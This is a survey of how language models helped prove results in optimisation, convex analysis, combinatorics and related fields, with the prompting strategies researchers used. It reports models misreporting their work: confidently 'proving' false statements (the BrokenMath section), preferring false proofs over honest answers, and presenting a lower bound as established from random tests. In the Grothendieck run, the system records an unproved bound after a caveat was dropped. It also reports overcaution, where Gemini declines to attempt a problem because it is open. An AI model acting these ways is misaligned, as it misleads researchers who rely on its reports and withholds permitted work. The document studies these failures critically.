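### Does Nesterov's method settle on one point?

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum to gradient descent. With momentum, the gap between the function's value and its minimum after *k* steps shrinks like 1/*k*² instead of 1/*k*. This does not guarantee that the algorithm settles on a single point, because a function can reach its minimum at many points. The function *x*² of two variables *x* and *y*, for example, is lowest everywhere along the line *x* = 0, so an algorithm could get ever closer to that line while drifting along it forever. Researchers had long known that ordinary gradient descent settles on a single point, but they did not know whether Nesterov's method does too.

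Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, and others in the field had tried without success to determine whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method converges to a single point. In October 2025 Ryu tried again with GPT-5 Pro. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) proved that the method does.

They began, as researchers in this area often do, with a continuous version in which the algorithm's position *X* moves smoothly in time:

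*X*″ + (3/*t*)*X*′ + ∇*f*(*X*) = 0.

This describes a ball rolling on the graph of *f* with friction that fades over time. Earlier researchers proved convergence when the friction coefficient is greater than 3 by showing that certain integrals are finite. Their method fails at 3, the value that corresponds to Nesterov's algorithm. Jang and Ryu suspect that the integrals can be infinite there, in which case the usual approach could not have worked.

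### The step that settled it

The path of *X* stays in a bounded region, so it must keep returning close to at least one lowest point. The task is to show that there cannot be two, *a* and *b*. For any lowest point *z*, with *f*\* as the lowest value, define the energy

*E*_z(*t*) = *t*²(*f*(*X*) − *f*\*) + ½|*tX*′ + 2(*X* − *z*)|².

Researchers already knew that this energy never increases. Since it cannot be negative, it approaches a limit.

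The new step is to subtract the energy for *b* from the energy for *a*. Most of the terms do not depend on *z* and cancel. Let *D*(*t*) be the squared distance from *X* to *a* minus the squared distance from *X* to *b*. What remains is the equation

*tD*′ + 2*D* = *E*_a − *E*_b.

The right-hand side approaches a limit. Multiplying both sides by *t* turns the left-hand side into the derivative of *t*²*D*, so *D* is half a weighted average of the right-hand side's past values, plus a term that tends to zero. *D* therefore also approaches a limit. But *D* is close to −|*a* − *b*|² whenever the path returns close to *a*, and close to +|*a* − *b*|² whenever it returns close to *b*. *D* has only one limit, so *a* and *b* must be the same point.

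### Ryu's part and the model's

The work took about twelve hours over three days and went through nearly a dozen approaches, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. Ryu discarded the bad ones, kept a list of facts that held up, and decided when to give up on an approach. He used a new chat when he wanted the model to check something, because it caught errors better there than in the conversation that had produced them.

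The turning point came when the model proposed restructuring the equations. The proposal was wrong as written, but Ryu saw that part of its structure was worth keeping. He worked that part out rigorously himself, then asked the model narrower questions.

The two accounts differ on who put the final argument together. Jang and Ryu write that ChatGPT ultimately produced it. In OpenAI's article, GPT-5 suggested several key steps but could not combine them into a complete proof, and Ryu wrote the proof himself. The paper includes the log of a later experiment but not the original conversations, so readers cannot check which account is right. In both accounts, the model generated the ideas and Ryu chose among them.

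Extending the result from the continuous version to Nesterov's actual algorithm was easier. Jang and Ryu gave ChatGPT the finished proof and the statement of the new theorem, and asked for a similar proof. They think they could have done this themselves in a day or two, and the speed of another group's work supports that estimate. Ryu announced the continuous result on October 21, and by October 24 Radu Boţ, Jalal Fadili and Dang-Khoa Nguyen had built on it and independently proved the theorem for the algorithm. Their version also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and a related method called FISTA.

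Starting from the continuous version also mattered. When Jang and Ryu asked GPT-5 and later models to prove the theorem for the algorithm directly, the models failed.

### A one-prompt proof with a gap

After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt for the continuous problem. On the third trial, GPT-5 Pro answered it with a proof that they describe as complete and correct. The prompt ends with what Jang and Ryu call a mild hint, a suggestion to consider pairs of possible limit points and see what happens to them along the path. The hint does lead towards the decisive step of subtracting one energy from another, since that requires two points, but the model still had to think of the subtraction.

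The printed answer has a gap that the paper does not mention. GPT-5 Pro modified the energy by subtracting the integral of *s*(*f*(*X*(*s*)) − *f*\*) over past times *s*, and it asserted that the result is bounded below. That is true only if the integral over all time is finite, which is one of the estimates that Jang and Ryu say nobody has established for this friction. The answer then uses this claim to find moments when the path is near a limit point and almost at rest.

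The model's idea was right, but its argument does not hold. A short repair is to subtract one energy from the other, which cancels the integrals, and then apply the averaging argument from the published proof.

Jang and Ryu made a similar mistake in an earlier version of their paper, which claimed partial results for friction coefficients from 1 up to 3. These were based on an argument from the model that looked like a natural extension of the main proof. They later found an error that invalidated all of these results, and the whole range is open again. They say they checked this part less carefully because it was not their main result.

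### A lemma in convex analysis

In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, Adil Salim (2025) describes working with GPT-5 Pro on a lemma he needed for a project on optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. He published the full annotated conversation, so readers can follow individual errors from one answer to the next.

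The lemma concerns a strictly convex function φ to which a small perturbation *th* is added, where *h* is a smooth function that is zero outside a bounded region and *t* is a small number. The sum may not be convex, so the lemma uses its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. It states that, at almost every point *x*, the gradient of the envelope is ∇φ(*x*) + *t*∇*h*(*x*), up to an error that shrinks faster than *t*. Salim does not say for certain that the lemma is new.

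GPT-5 Pro correctly showed that φ lies above a parabola that touches it at *x*. It then concluded that φ + *th* curves upwards throughout a small ball around *x*, and therefore that the envelope and the function agree on the whole ball. This does not follow, because the parabola bounds the curvature of φ only at *x*. A convex function can have curvature 1 at *x* and curvature 0 on small patches arbitrarily close to *x*.

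Salim marks this mistake four times in the transcript. When he asked the model directly whether the curvature had to stay positive near *x*, it answered no and gave a correct counterexample, then repeated the mistake in its next answer.

The exchange still led to the right statement. When Salim asked why the parabola implied anything about the envelope, GPT-5 Pro weakened its claim to say that the envelope equals φ + *th* at *x* itself once *t* is below a threshold that depends on *x*. Salim considers this the hardest part of the problem. He misread the claim at first and objected that it would force φ + *th* to be convex, and the model correctly replied that it concerned only one point.

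Proving the claim took more corrections. Salim suggested showing that φ + *th* lies above its tangent plane at *x* everywhere, since the envelope must then touch the function at *x*. GPT-5 Pro proved this inside a ball of radius *r*. For points outside the ball, it bounded the effect of *th* by a term that grows with the square of the distance from *x*, then replaced the distance with *r*, which makes the term too small because these points can be farther than *r* from *x*. Salim marked this error five times. As in Problem 4 of the Gödel Test, GPT-5 used an inequality where it does not hold.

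When Salim pointed out that the term keeps growing outside the ball, the model switched to the simpler fact that *h* is bounded, but it also changed the slope of the plane, which broke the part of the proof that had worked. Salim finished the proof himself by noting that outside the ball, φ stays a fixed margin above a suitable plane, while *th* can change by at most 2|*t*| times the largest value of |*h*|, which is less than the margin when *t* is small enough. The model proved in one attempt that the gradients also agree, and that proof went into the paper.

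### Chasing convex sets

Christian Coester of Oxford contributed a case about online algorithms to the November 2025 collection. These algorithms must act before all their input is available. In convex body chasing, an algorithm receives a sequence of convex sets one at a time and must move to a point in each before the next arrives. Its competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between the distance it travels and the shortest possible distance for someone who knows the whole sequence. Researchers had shown that the best achievable ratio in *d* dimensions lies between √*d* and *d*.

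For *d* = 2, other researchers had raised the lower bound from √2, about 1.414, to 1.5358, using straight lines as the sets. They listed a few specific lines with six numerical constants. Coester wanted a cleaner version in which the line moves continuously. GPT-5 at first only reproved 1.5358 and did not identify how the continuous version would help. However, π/2, about 1.571, appeared as a target in a preview of its reasoning, without explanation. Coester had not thought of that number, and he says it may have inspired the plan he then devised.

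In his plan, the algorithm starts at the origin, and the line starts horizontal and rotates around the point (1, 0). The point on the line closest to the origin traces a semicircle of length π/2, while someone who knows how the line will move walks straight to (1, 0), a distance of 1. An algorithm can do better only by cutting inside the semicircle. When it does, the line reverses and rotates around another point at distance 1 from the origin. The algorithm is then outside a new semicircle and has gained nothing.

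If the line reverses at the exact moment the algorithm crosses the semicircle, the algorithm might cross the new semicircle immediately, and the process could get stuck in an endless series of reversals. Coester planned to rule this out with a complicated argument about speeds. GPT-5 suggested a much simpler approach: reverse the line only once the algorithm is a small distance ε inside the semicircle, then let ε shrink to zero.

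Coester next tried to extend the construction to three dimensions, without success. He had asked GPT-5 about every dimension at once, and it proposed splitting the space into *k* = ⌊*d*/2⌋ separate planes and running the two-dimensional construction in each plane in turn. The algorithm travels at least π/2 in each plane, or *k*π/2 in total. Someone who knows the future can move in a straight line to the final point, a distance of √*k*. The ratio is therefore at least (π/2)√*k*, or about 1.11√*d* for even *d*. The model made errors in carrying this out, which Coester found easy to repair. When *d* is 3 or 5, the formula gives less than the old bound of √*d*.

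Coester was most impressed by a different answer, about a natural algorithm that always moves to the point of the current set closest to the start. He asked GPT-5, without any guidance, to prove or disprove that this algorithm never travels more than π/2 when each set lies inside the one before. After 16 minutes the model returned a counterexample that zigzags between two directions at angles proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these angles is infinite, so the algorithm travels an unlimited distance, but the sum of their squares is finite, which keeps the whole path within a distance of 1 from the start. One justification in the proof was wrong, and Coester replaced it with a single line.

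### The most informative Boolean function

By 2026, some collaborations had a computer check the entire argument. Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026), in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, proved a conjecture of Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar. It concerns *n* random bits, each flipped independently with probability *p*. The conjecture is that the resulting bits reveal at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information about the answer to any single yes-or-no question about the originals, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

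Asking for a single original bit reaches this limit. For *p* = 0.1 it gives 0.531 bits of information, while the majority of three bits gives about 0.457. Courtade and Kumar had checked the conjecture by computer for up to seven bits.

The proof tracks how uncertainty about the answer grows as the noise increases. The growth rate is the average of a quantity defined on pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. In an earlier paper, Zijie Chen, Amin Gohari and Chandra Nair had split the inputs into halves and used induction on *n* to reduce the problem to a single inequality about two random numbers between 0 and 1. The inequality fixes each number's average and average entropy, giving four constraints. They proposed a function φ that would settle the conjecture for questions with equally likely answers if it satisfied the inequality, but they could not prove that it did.

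The worst case for the inequality needs at most five pairs of values for the two numbers, so finding it is an optimisation problem with up to 14 variables (ten coordinates and four free probabilities). Chen and colleagues avoided solving it directly by finding explicit lower bounds that depend only on the four constrained averages. They then divided the possible averages into regions and proved the inequality in each one. For questions with unequal answers, they needed a second function, ψ, and used whichever of the two functions was larger.

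The proof uses ordinary estimates near the edges, where some quantities become infinite. Elsewhere, a program divided each region into small boxes and proved a sufficient inequality on every box using interval arithmetic, which computes a guaranteed range instead of a rounded number. One region required 160,789 boxes. A Lean formalisation covers the whole proof, including these calculations.

The framework and φ predate this paper, so people supplied the reduction that everything else depends on. The introduction is less clear about where the combined function came from. Chen and colleagues write only that its choice "was found in the course of this work".

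Several groups proved the conjecture at about the same time. Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran used a substantially different method, and the two teams posted their papers together. Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami also wrote a proof. They state that AI systems produced the detailed derivations, while they gave high-level direction and feedback and did the final review.

### The Grothendieck constant

Suppose each row and column of a table of numbers is assigned +1 or −1, and each entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. Finding the signs that make the total as large as possible is hard in general. The problem becomes easy if each row and column gets a unit vector instead of a sign, and each entry is multiplied by the inner product of its row's and column's vectors, but the largest total can then be higher. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the largest total is 2 with signs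 and 2√2, about 2.83, with vectors. Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1953 that the ratio of the largest vector total to the largest sign total never exceeds a fixed number, whatever the table. The smallest such number is the Grothendieck constant, and nobody knows its exact value.

Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, describe how they narrowed the range:

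| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.6769… | 1.7822… |
| After | 6π/11 = 1.7135… | 1.7818… |

Other recent papers had improved the old lower bound by at most 10⁻¹² and the old upper bound by about 10⁻⁵, too little to show in the table. The new range is about a third narrower, almost entirely because of the better lower bound. The first digit after the decimal point is now known to be 7.

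The new upper bound came from conversations with GPT-5.5 Pro. It uses a rounding scheme, a rule for turning vectors back into signs, and the scheme's worst-case loss limits the constant. The lower bound came from an automated system that ran about 240 sessions from June 16 to July 24, 2026. In each session, a reasoning model (first GPT-5.5 Pro, later GPT-5.6 Sol) read the reports of earlier sessions and chose a direction, and a coding agent ran the requested calculations. The reasoning model's 2,091 calls cost an estimated $5,400.

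The researchers steered the system through a bulletin, a file that the models read as they worked. They added about forty dated instructions without stopping the run, and three of these instructions shaped the lower bound.

The system first looked for better rounding schemes. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ideas, and all of them failed for the same reason. It was starting on a seventh when the researchers told it to treat the failures as evidence that no scheme could do much better, and to prove it. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had shown that mixtures of schemes come arbitrarily close to the true constant, so a limit on all schemes gives a lower bound on the constant. All earlier lower bounds had come from constructing a hard table.

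The system soon proved a limit for two-dimensional schemes, then spent fourteen sessions failing to extend it to all dimensions and to mixtures. The researchers told it to stop refining the two-dimensional case and spend several sessions on theory alone. The reasoning model found the decisive idea in session 56.

A function *H*(*t*) = *b*₁*t* + *b*₃*t*³ + … measures the quality of each scheme, and mixing schemes averages their coefficients. The system had been working with nonlinear inequalities, which an average can violate even if every scheme satisfies them. For example, the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy *y* ≤ *x*², but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. If every scheme satisfies a linear inequality, their average does too. The model therefore looked for linear inequalities between *b*₁ and *b*₃ and found a family of them, including *b*₃ ≥ 2*b*₁ − 11/6, which gives the bound 6π/11.

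The strongest member of the family would give 9π/16, about 1.767, but it depends on an unproved inequality. The system was inclined to pursue the strongest bound it could get, but the researchers instructed it to finish one complete proof first. It proved the 6π/11 case in session 57. Later review sessions revealed a gap in the treatment of mixtures and an inequality applied in the wrong direction, and the system repaired both. The researchers then verified the proof themselves.

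### A record that the system had to withdraw

In session 44 the system recorded an upper bound of 1.7802, better than the published one, but it had no valid proof. The figure came from a fast numerical method that the system had built in session 4 with a note that its results were safe only for exploration. Later summaries omitted that note, as well as a test the system had proved in session 8 that would have exposed the problem. The system withdrew the bound 25 days later, after having to prove the test again.

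The run also produced lower bounds of about 1.7311 and 1.7415 and an upper bound of 1.7813. All three passed the system's own checks, but Li and colleagues have not verified them and so do not state them as theorems.

They conclude that the system was strong at carrying out a plan and weaker at choosing one. The run supports this, though there was no comparison run without the instructions. They had also suggested turning limits on schemes into a lower bound in their original problem statement, so their first instruction was to act on that idea.

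### Where the decisive ideas came from

| Case | What people supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | A paper with a weaker theorem | The whole proof |
| Nesterov's method | The continuous version, the choice among ideas, the repair | The proposal that led to the proof |
| Convex envelope | The lemma, the tangent-plane method, the end of the proof | The exact claim at a single point, the gradient step |
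| Convex body chasing | The rotating line | The delay ε, the split into planes |
| Grothendieck lower bound | The switch to a limit on all schemes, the order of work | The linear inequality and its proof |

The Boolean function proof fits this pattern as far as its history shows, since people had found the reduction before the collaboration began. In each case the model's best contribution was small and exact, and it came after someone had narrowed the problem enough for a small step to finish it. Coester's split into planes is a partial exception, because his focus on three dimensions had kept him from seeing the simple solution, and a broader question led to it.

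The evidence for crediting the models is uneven. Salim published the relevant part of his conversation, and Li and colleagues worked from logs. Coester could not share the conversation that produced ε because his university's licence does not allow it. For Nesterov's method, the best evidence that the model could supply the decisive step itself is the later experiment, in which the model proposed subtracting the energies after a one-sentence hint.

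## What the prompter's instructions and corrections change

The people in these cases did very different amounts of the mathematics. Some only chose a problem and attached a paper. Others told the model to keep working, asked for a complete proof or had it check a claim, none of which requires knowing how the solution goes. Pointing out an error requires following the argument, and proposing a direction requires judging where the solution lies. The prompter contributes most by supplying the idea itself. The table orders the earlier cases from the least mathematical input to the most.

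| Move | Case | Failure it answered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Unit distance problem | None | Disproof without any replies |
| Attach a paper | Step size in gradient descent | None | Better bound in 17 minutes |
| Hide that the problem is open | Price and Barreto's Erdős problems | Little progress | Better attempts, by their account |
| Demand persistence | Cycle double cover | Giving up early | Proof in under an hour |
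| Demand persistence | AdaBoost | Refusals, partial answers | Nothing useful |
| Ask for the full proof | Gödel Test, Problem 3 | Skipped steps | Same guarantee, full derivation |
| Ask for a new guarantee | Gödel Test, Problem 4 | Clinging to the source papers | New formula, wrong proof |
| Require a log | Knuth's cycles | Lost thread | Solution built on an old entry |
| Check in a fresh chat | Nesterov's method | Convincing false proofs | More errors caught |
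| Point out an error | Convex envelope | Same false step, repeated | A weaker claim that was true |
| Propose a direction | AdaBoost | Trying to prove a false statement | Counterexample |
| Propose a direction | Grothendieck constant | Six failed schemes | New lower bound |
| Replace the question | Latin squares | Algebraic dead end | New lower bound |
| Supply the idea | Convex body chasing | Reproving the old bound | Bound of π/2 |

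A short instruction can matter a great deal or not at all. Telling GPT-5.4 Pro to keep pushing on AdaBoost produced no result, but telling it to look for a disproof led to the counterexample. Most of the prompter's moves in the upper half of the table could be worded the same way for any problem, so a program could issue them.

### An Olympiad problem and 24,000 lines of logs

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Reasoning*, tried to find out how little a prompter needs to contribute. They worked on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only six of about 600 contestants solved. AI systems had also failed on it, according to public reports. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

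In a 4 × 4 grid, suppose the holes are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3, reading down the rows. Five tiles cover the other squares, with a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it. If the holes were along the diagonal, it would take six tiles.

When Wu and colleagues asked only for the answer, GPT-5 gave 2*n* − 2 tiles for an *n* × *n* grid, or 4,048 for the 2025 × 2025 grid. After they told it to enumerate small cases and check its code, it found that the 4 × 4 grid needs only five. Its next formula was (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down, which matches the true minimum for every size from 2 to 8 but gives 13 instead of 12 at size 9. The prompter then pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested studying only square sizes. GPT-5 found a pattern in the best arrangements for sizes 4, 9, 16 and 25 and used it to derive the formula *n* + 2√*n* − 3, which gives the correct answer of 2,112 for 2025.

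To prove that no arrangement does better, Gemini 3 Pro used a fooling set, which is a set of covered squares chosen so that any rectangle containing two of them also contains a hole. No tile can cover two such squares, so there must be at least as many tiles as squares in the set. One square beside each hole gives *n* of them. The rest come from a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres, applied to the list of the holes' columns from the top row down. The lengths of the longest rising and longest falling subsequences in that list multiply to at least *n*, so they add up to at least 2√*n*, which is 90 here.

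Some early prompts revealed parts of this argument. One read "Consider cells adjacent to holes as candidates for the Fooling Set". Later prompts, such as "Write code to verify your construction" or a request for five different strategies, could have applied to any problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already have the necessary knowledge and lack only the judgement to apply it.

Prompting alone was not enough. The models needed to run Python, which exposed the false formulas, and they needed notes in files because results got lost between sessions. Wu and colleagues also had to change models partway through. Every scheme GPT-5 tried for the proof failed, while Gemini 3 Pro, asked to find the answer itself, settled on 3,037.

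The case for generic prompts is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. According to an appendix, the prompter seems to have told Gemini outright in the original log to use a fooling set, to save time after failed attempts, and some later hints were still specific, including the one about rising and falling sequences. The prompt about square sizes was worded generically, but someone had to pick that special feature of 2025 over others. Published solutions already existed, so the prompters may have been able to recognise a good direction. The prompts also became more generic at about the time Gemini took over the proof, so the change of model may explain the success.

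Even asking the model to check its work with code helps only if someone reads the result carefully. In one quoted exchange, Gemini tested its construction on 100 random 10 × 10 arrangements, succeeded on 98 and presented the lower bound as established, although a proof requires the construction to work in every case.

### When the prompt states something false

A prompter may propose a wrong direction. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models "prove" a false statement because the prompt presents it as true. They had a model turn each of more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions into a plausible falsehood. An Olympiad medallist then refined or discarded the results, leaving 501. For example, a problem that asked for all functions satisfying a certain equation became a request to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

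GPT-5 claimed to prove 28.5% of the false statements, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%. The rates were higher on problems that call for a proof instead of a numerical answer. GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not, as is the case for most research questions.

Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each false statement, which is true. It attempted a proof in 97.7% of cases. The same model had claimed to prove more than half of the false statements, so the wording of the request largely determined which side it argued.

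These problems are at most undergraduate level, and each was a whole question, whereas a prompter in a research dialogue is more likely to suggest a single lemma. The danger is plausibly similar or worse in research, because nobody has an official solution to compare with. In the Gödel Test, Feldman and Karbasi's own formula for Problem 2 was wrong, but they had kept it out of the prompt, and GPT-5 derived a valid bound. If they had asked GPT-5 to prove their formula, it might have produced a flawed proof.

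Asking the model to check the statement before proving it helps. That instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B the rates were:

| Setup | False statements "proved" |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.5% |
| Told to check the statement first | 43.7% |
| Loop in which the model verifies and revises its answer | 43.1% |
| Same loop, with a warning about false statements | 32.1% |

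Having the larger model, Qwen3-235B, pick the best of its four answers lowered its rate by only 8.4 points, because it often chose a false proof over an honest answer.

All these models are old. A newer test, BrokenArXiv, uses false statements based on recent research papers, which is closer to what a working mathematician faces. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets no points for claiming to prove the statement and three for saying plainly that it is false.

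### What Google's researchers learned to ask for

Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe the same bias in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*. When they asked for a proof of a false conjecture, Gemini tended to cover the gaps with confident but vague arguments, so they recommend the wording "prove or refute". Drawing on case studies mostly in theoretical computer science, they also suggest breaking a problem into lemmas that can be checked, naming the exact step that is wrong, and supplying an outline for the model to fill in. They have the model list every outside theorem it relies on, then they look up the exact statements and paste them back in.

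A prompter can also have the model review a proof, then criticise and revise its own review twice. With this prompt, a Google model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint. The preprint's definition required two short digests to match for every random choice, but its construction guaranteed a match only with high probability. Two outside experts confirmed the flaw.

Sometimes the prompter has to stop a model from answering an easier question. Simina Brânzei and two colleagues wanted to show that finding a local minimum on any given graph takes many queries. Gemini kept constructing a particularly hard graph instead of working with the given one. They got further with a prompt that told it to keep the graph fixed, attached earlier papers and asked first about trees.

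The collection's main combinatorial case concerns bicliques. A biclique consists of two groups of points in a graph, with every point of one group linked to every point of the other. One can divide the links of any graph among bicliques, and the size of the division is the sum of the number of points in each biclique. A triangle has a division of size 5, because two of its links form a biclique with three points and the remaining link has two. A fractional division gives each biclique a weight, and the weights of the bicliques containing any one link must add up to 1. Giving weight 1/2 to each of the triangle's three two-link bicliques produces a fractional division of size 3 × 1/2 × 3 = 4.5.

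Benjamin Przybocki, Bernardo Subercaseaux and two colleagues had shown that the worst graph with *n* points needs about ½ · *n*²/log₂ *n* without fractions. With fractions, the constant was known to lie between 0.265 and ½, and they left open whether it is below ½. Earlier results already gave a smaller constant for graphs in which every point links to at least 32% of the others, and for graphs in which that share stays well away from one half for every point. The researchers had considered separating the points with few links from the rest, but this seemed to work only if there were few such points, which they could not guarantee.

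They gave Gemini their paper and asked it to solve this problem, without mentioning their plan. It proposed a similar split but also found that the second result requires the shares to be away from one half only on average. Having many low-degree points is then no obstacle, because they pull the average away from one half.

The final proof counts a point as low-degree if it has fewer than 0.37*n* links. In the averaged result, such a point contributes at most 0.951 and any other point at most 1. If at least 1% of the points are low-degree, the constant is at most (0.01 × 0.951 + 0.99)/2, about 0.4998. If fewer than 1% are, the links among the other points contribute at most 0.464 and the remaining links about 0.032, for a total of about 0.496. Either way, the constant is below 0.4999.

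The rest of Gemini's proof could not be repaired. It gave the value of one expression as 0.31966 instead of 0.13933, and its version of the averaged result was false as stated. When asked for a rigorous proof, Gemini identified that the statement failed but missed the simple fix, which the researchers found. Their prompt had suggested no ideas. They contributed the paper with the other ingredients and, as with Ryu's work on Nesterov's method, recognised the one useful part of a failed proof.

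### Taking the paper away

Woodruff and colleagues found that attaching papers improves proofs in specialised areas, but one of their cases, about Steiner trees, shows the opposite effect. Steiner trees are the shortest networks that connect given points when extra junctions are allowed. In this case, each link of a graph becomes a point in space, and two points are √2 apart if their links share an endpoint and 2 apart otherwise. The conjecture was that the star, a graph in which all links share an endpoint, has the shortest network of any graph with the same number of links.

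Karthik C. S. of Rutgers University gave Gemini the paper containing the conjecture, and Gemini repeatedly declined to attempt it because the problem was open. When he removed the paper and left only the statement and definitions, Gemini attempted a proof. A stronger internal model, which did have the paper, had already identified a theorem by Kirszbraun as promising, but dropped the idea because the proof would not be elementary, although nobody had asked for an elementary proof. Karthik gave Gemini a summary of that attempt, and Gemini completed the argument. The proof moves the points of any graph onto those of the star, which never increases the distance between two points. Kirszbraun's theorem extends this map to the whole space without increasing any distance, so the map turns the graph's shortest network into a network for the star that is at most as long.

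The prompt with the least guidance in the collection let the model choose the problem. It attached a paper and asked Gemini to improve it by "identifying and solving an open question from it". In the paper, agents with submodular valuations receive items that arrive in random order, and each item goes to the agent who gains most from it. The paper includes a conjecture that an extra copy of an item, added at the end, brings on average no more gain than the original would if moved there. Gemini refuted this in one answer with a counterexample of three items and two agents, in which the average gains, summed over the items, are about 20.43 for the copies and 20.3 for the moved originals.

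### Eight problems with experts, 3,800 without

*Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, Charles University in Prague, 2026) presents eight results from a harness of the same name. In each round, several model calls work on the problem in parallel, and a critic decides what to keep in three shared files. The user can add instructions between rounds. Balko and colleagues rate six of the results as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous.

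A clear example of steering concerns collisions, pairs of different inputs for which a circuit gives the same output. The question was whether searching for collisions repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next search, lets someone solve more problems than a single search does. Bolzano invented a suitable test problem, but its proof after four rounds was flawed. Pavel Hubáček kept the test problem and told the system to "Discard the case analysis strategy" and show instead that the circuit almost certainly contains collisions that reveal nothing useful. Four more rounds produced a nearly complete proof. Writing that two-sentence instruction required knowledge of the subject.

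The distinction between guided and autonomous results is unclear. Balko and colleagues list a result about equilibria in games with many players as autonomous, though a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof. On the scale used here, that result belongs in the same category as Hubáček's.

One of the eight problems was the workshop question Rozhoň had given to GPT-5 in 2025, about dividing a set into parts. Bolzano went further than GPT-5 and showed that for three or more functions no fixed number of parts is enough. The condition is that each place receives at most *n* elements under at least one function. If the third function sends everything to one extra place that the others never use, the condition always holds and does not restrict the first two. Let the elements be the pairs (*i*, *j*) with *i* < *j* ≤ *N*, and let the first two functions send each pair to *i* and to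 *j*. Then pairs such as (1, 2) and (2, 3) cannot share a part, and the number of parts needed grows without limit as *N* does. Bolzano also proposed a stricter condition under which 2*nk*(*k* − 1) + 1 parts always suffice.

Nobody steered either attempt, so the improvement came from the rounds of criticism, from newer models or from luck. Balko and colleagues did not compare Bolzano with an ordinary chat.

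In a second paper titled *Bolzano*, in October, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) removed the expert from the solving stage. They extracted about 3,800 open problems from research papers and ran the system on each for two or four rounds, without problem-specific guidance.

| Source of problems | Problems | Solved (estimate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 90 | 5.6% |
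| Papers accepted to STOC 2026 | 420 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Earlier theory conferences | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |

The rows are not comparable. For STOC, Zámečník and colleagues counted only the four results that they had checked carefully and the papers' authors had confirmed, though for two of these the authors reviewed only the main idea. The other counts rely partly on models' assessments. Even so, a fixed procedure without expert intervention probably answered well over a hundred questions that mathematicians had thought worth publishing.

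### Does the expert still decide the outcome?

Several groups hold that a model needs an expert to get past an impasse. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) argues that an agent facing an insurmountable impasse needs a mathematician to diagnose it and choose a new direction. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show how often such an impasse occurs. In the system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), reviewer agents reject faulty code without human help, but when a search stalls, the system asks the user for "a mathematical intuition for a better pruning strategy". Xia and colleagues believe that their Latin square project would have stayed in its algebraic dead end without the researcher, because Claude never proposed the change of question.

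The logs give this view some support. The Grothendieck system found its decisive idea only after the researchers redirected it, and Bolzano changed its proof strategy after Hubáček's message. But nobody continued either run without the intervention to see what would have happened.

Other evidence suggests that automatic critics and better models are taking over much of this work. In the AdaBoost project, Wang still chose the direction, but a critic model recommended changes more readily than the solver, which was deep in a long conversation. A prompter can also write generic moves into the opening prompt, as OpenAI did for the cycle double cover conjecture, instead of making them by hand. On known theorems, Yang and colleagues found that for most models, one automatic discussion solved more problems than ten fresh attempts.

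Comparing steered with unsteered successes cannot show what difference steering makes, because people step in when a model is stuck. The steered cases are therefore likely to include harder problems or weaker models. Many of them date from 2025 and early 2026, while the unit distance and cycle double cover results came from later models. The Grothendieck run is an exception, since it took place in June and July 2026 and the researchers' directions still shaped the result.

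The best way to test a particular piece of help is to give the same model the same problem with and without it, but few people have tried this. The TCSExam benchmark tested supplied lemmas and proof ideas this way. They more than doubled Kimi K3's score, but GPT-6 Astra without them still proved twice as many theorems as Kimi K3 with them, so on these theorems using a stronger model made more difference than the help.

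*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) describes one of the few such comparisons on an open problem. The problem is to find how large a certain ratio can be, and the best earlier construction gave 23/11, about 2.09. The researchers ran an automatic pipeline from three starting prompts, for ten turns each. When the prompt gave background from the earlier paper and asked for a better lower bound, the pipeline reached 8/3, about 2.67, and also answered a side question from that paper. It got stuck when the prompt left out the background, and also when the prompt asked for an upper bound.

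The researchers warn that the difference could be noise. If each of the three prompts had a one-in-three chance of success, there would be a 44% chance that exactly one of the three runs succeeded.

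## How the model's work enters a published paper

Before a correct argument in a transcript can become a paper, someone has to check it, find out whether it is new, write it up and say who did what.

### From transcript to theorem

In *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe using a model in a study of Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that finds one marked item among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, or about 1,000 steps for a million items. The researchers began with a loose idea of connecting quantum algorithms to optimisation on curved spaces. They asked the model for possible directions, used its answer as a rough guide to what to read, and settled on Grover's algorithm after several more rounds.

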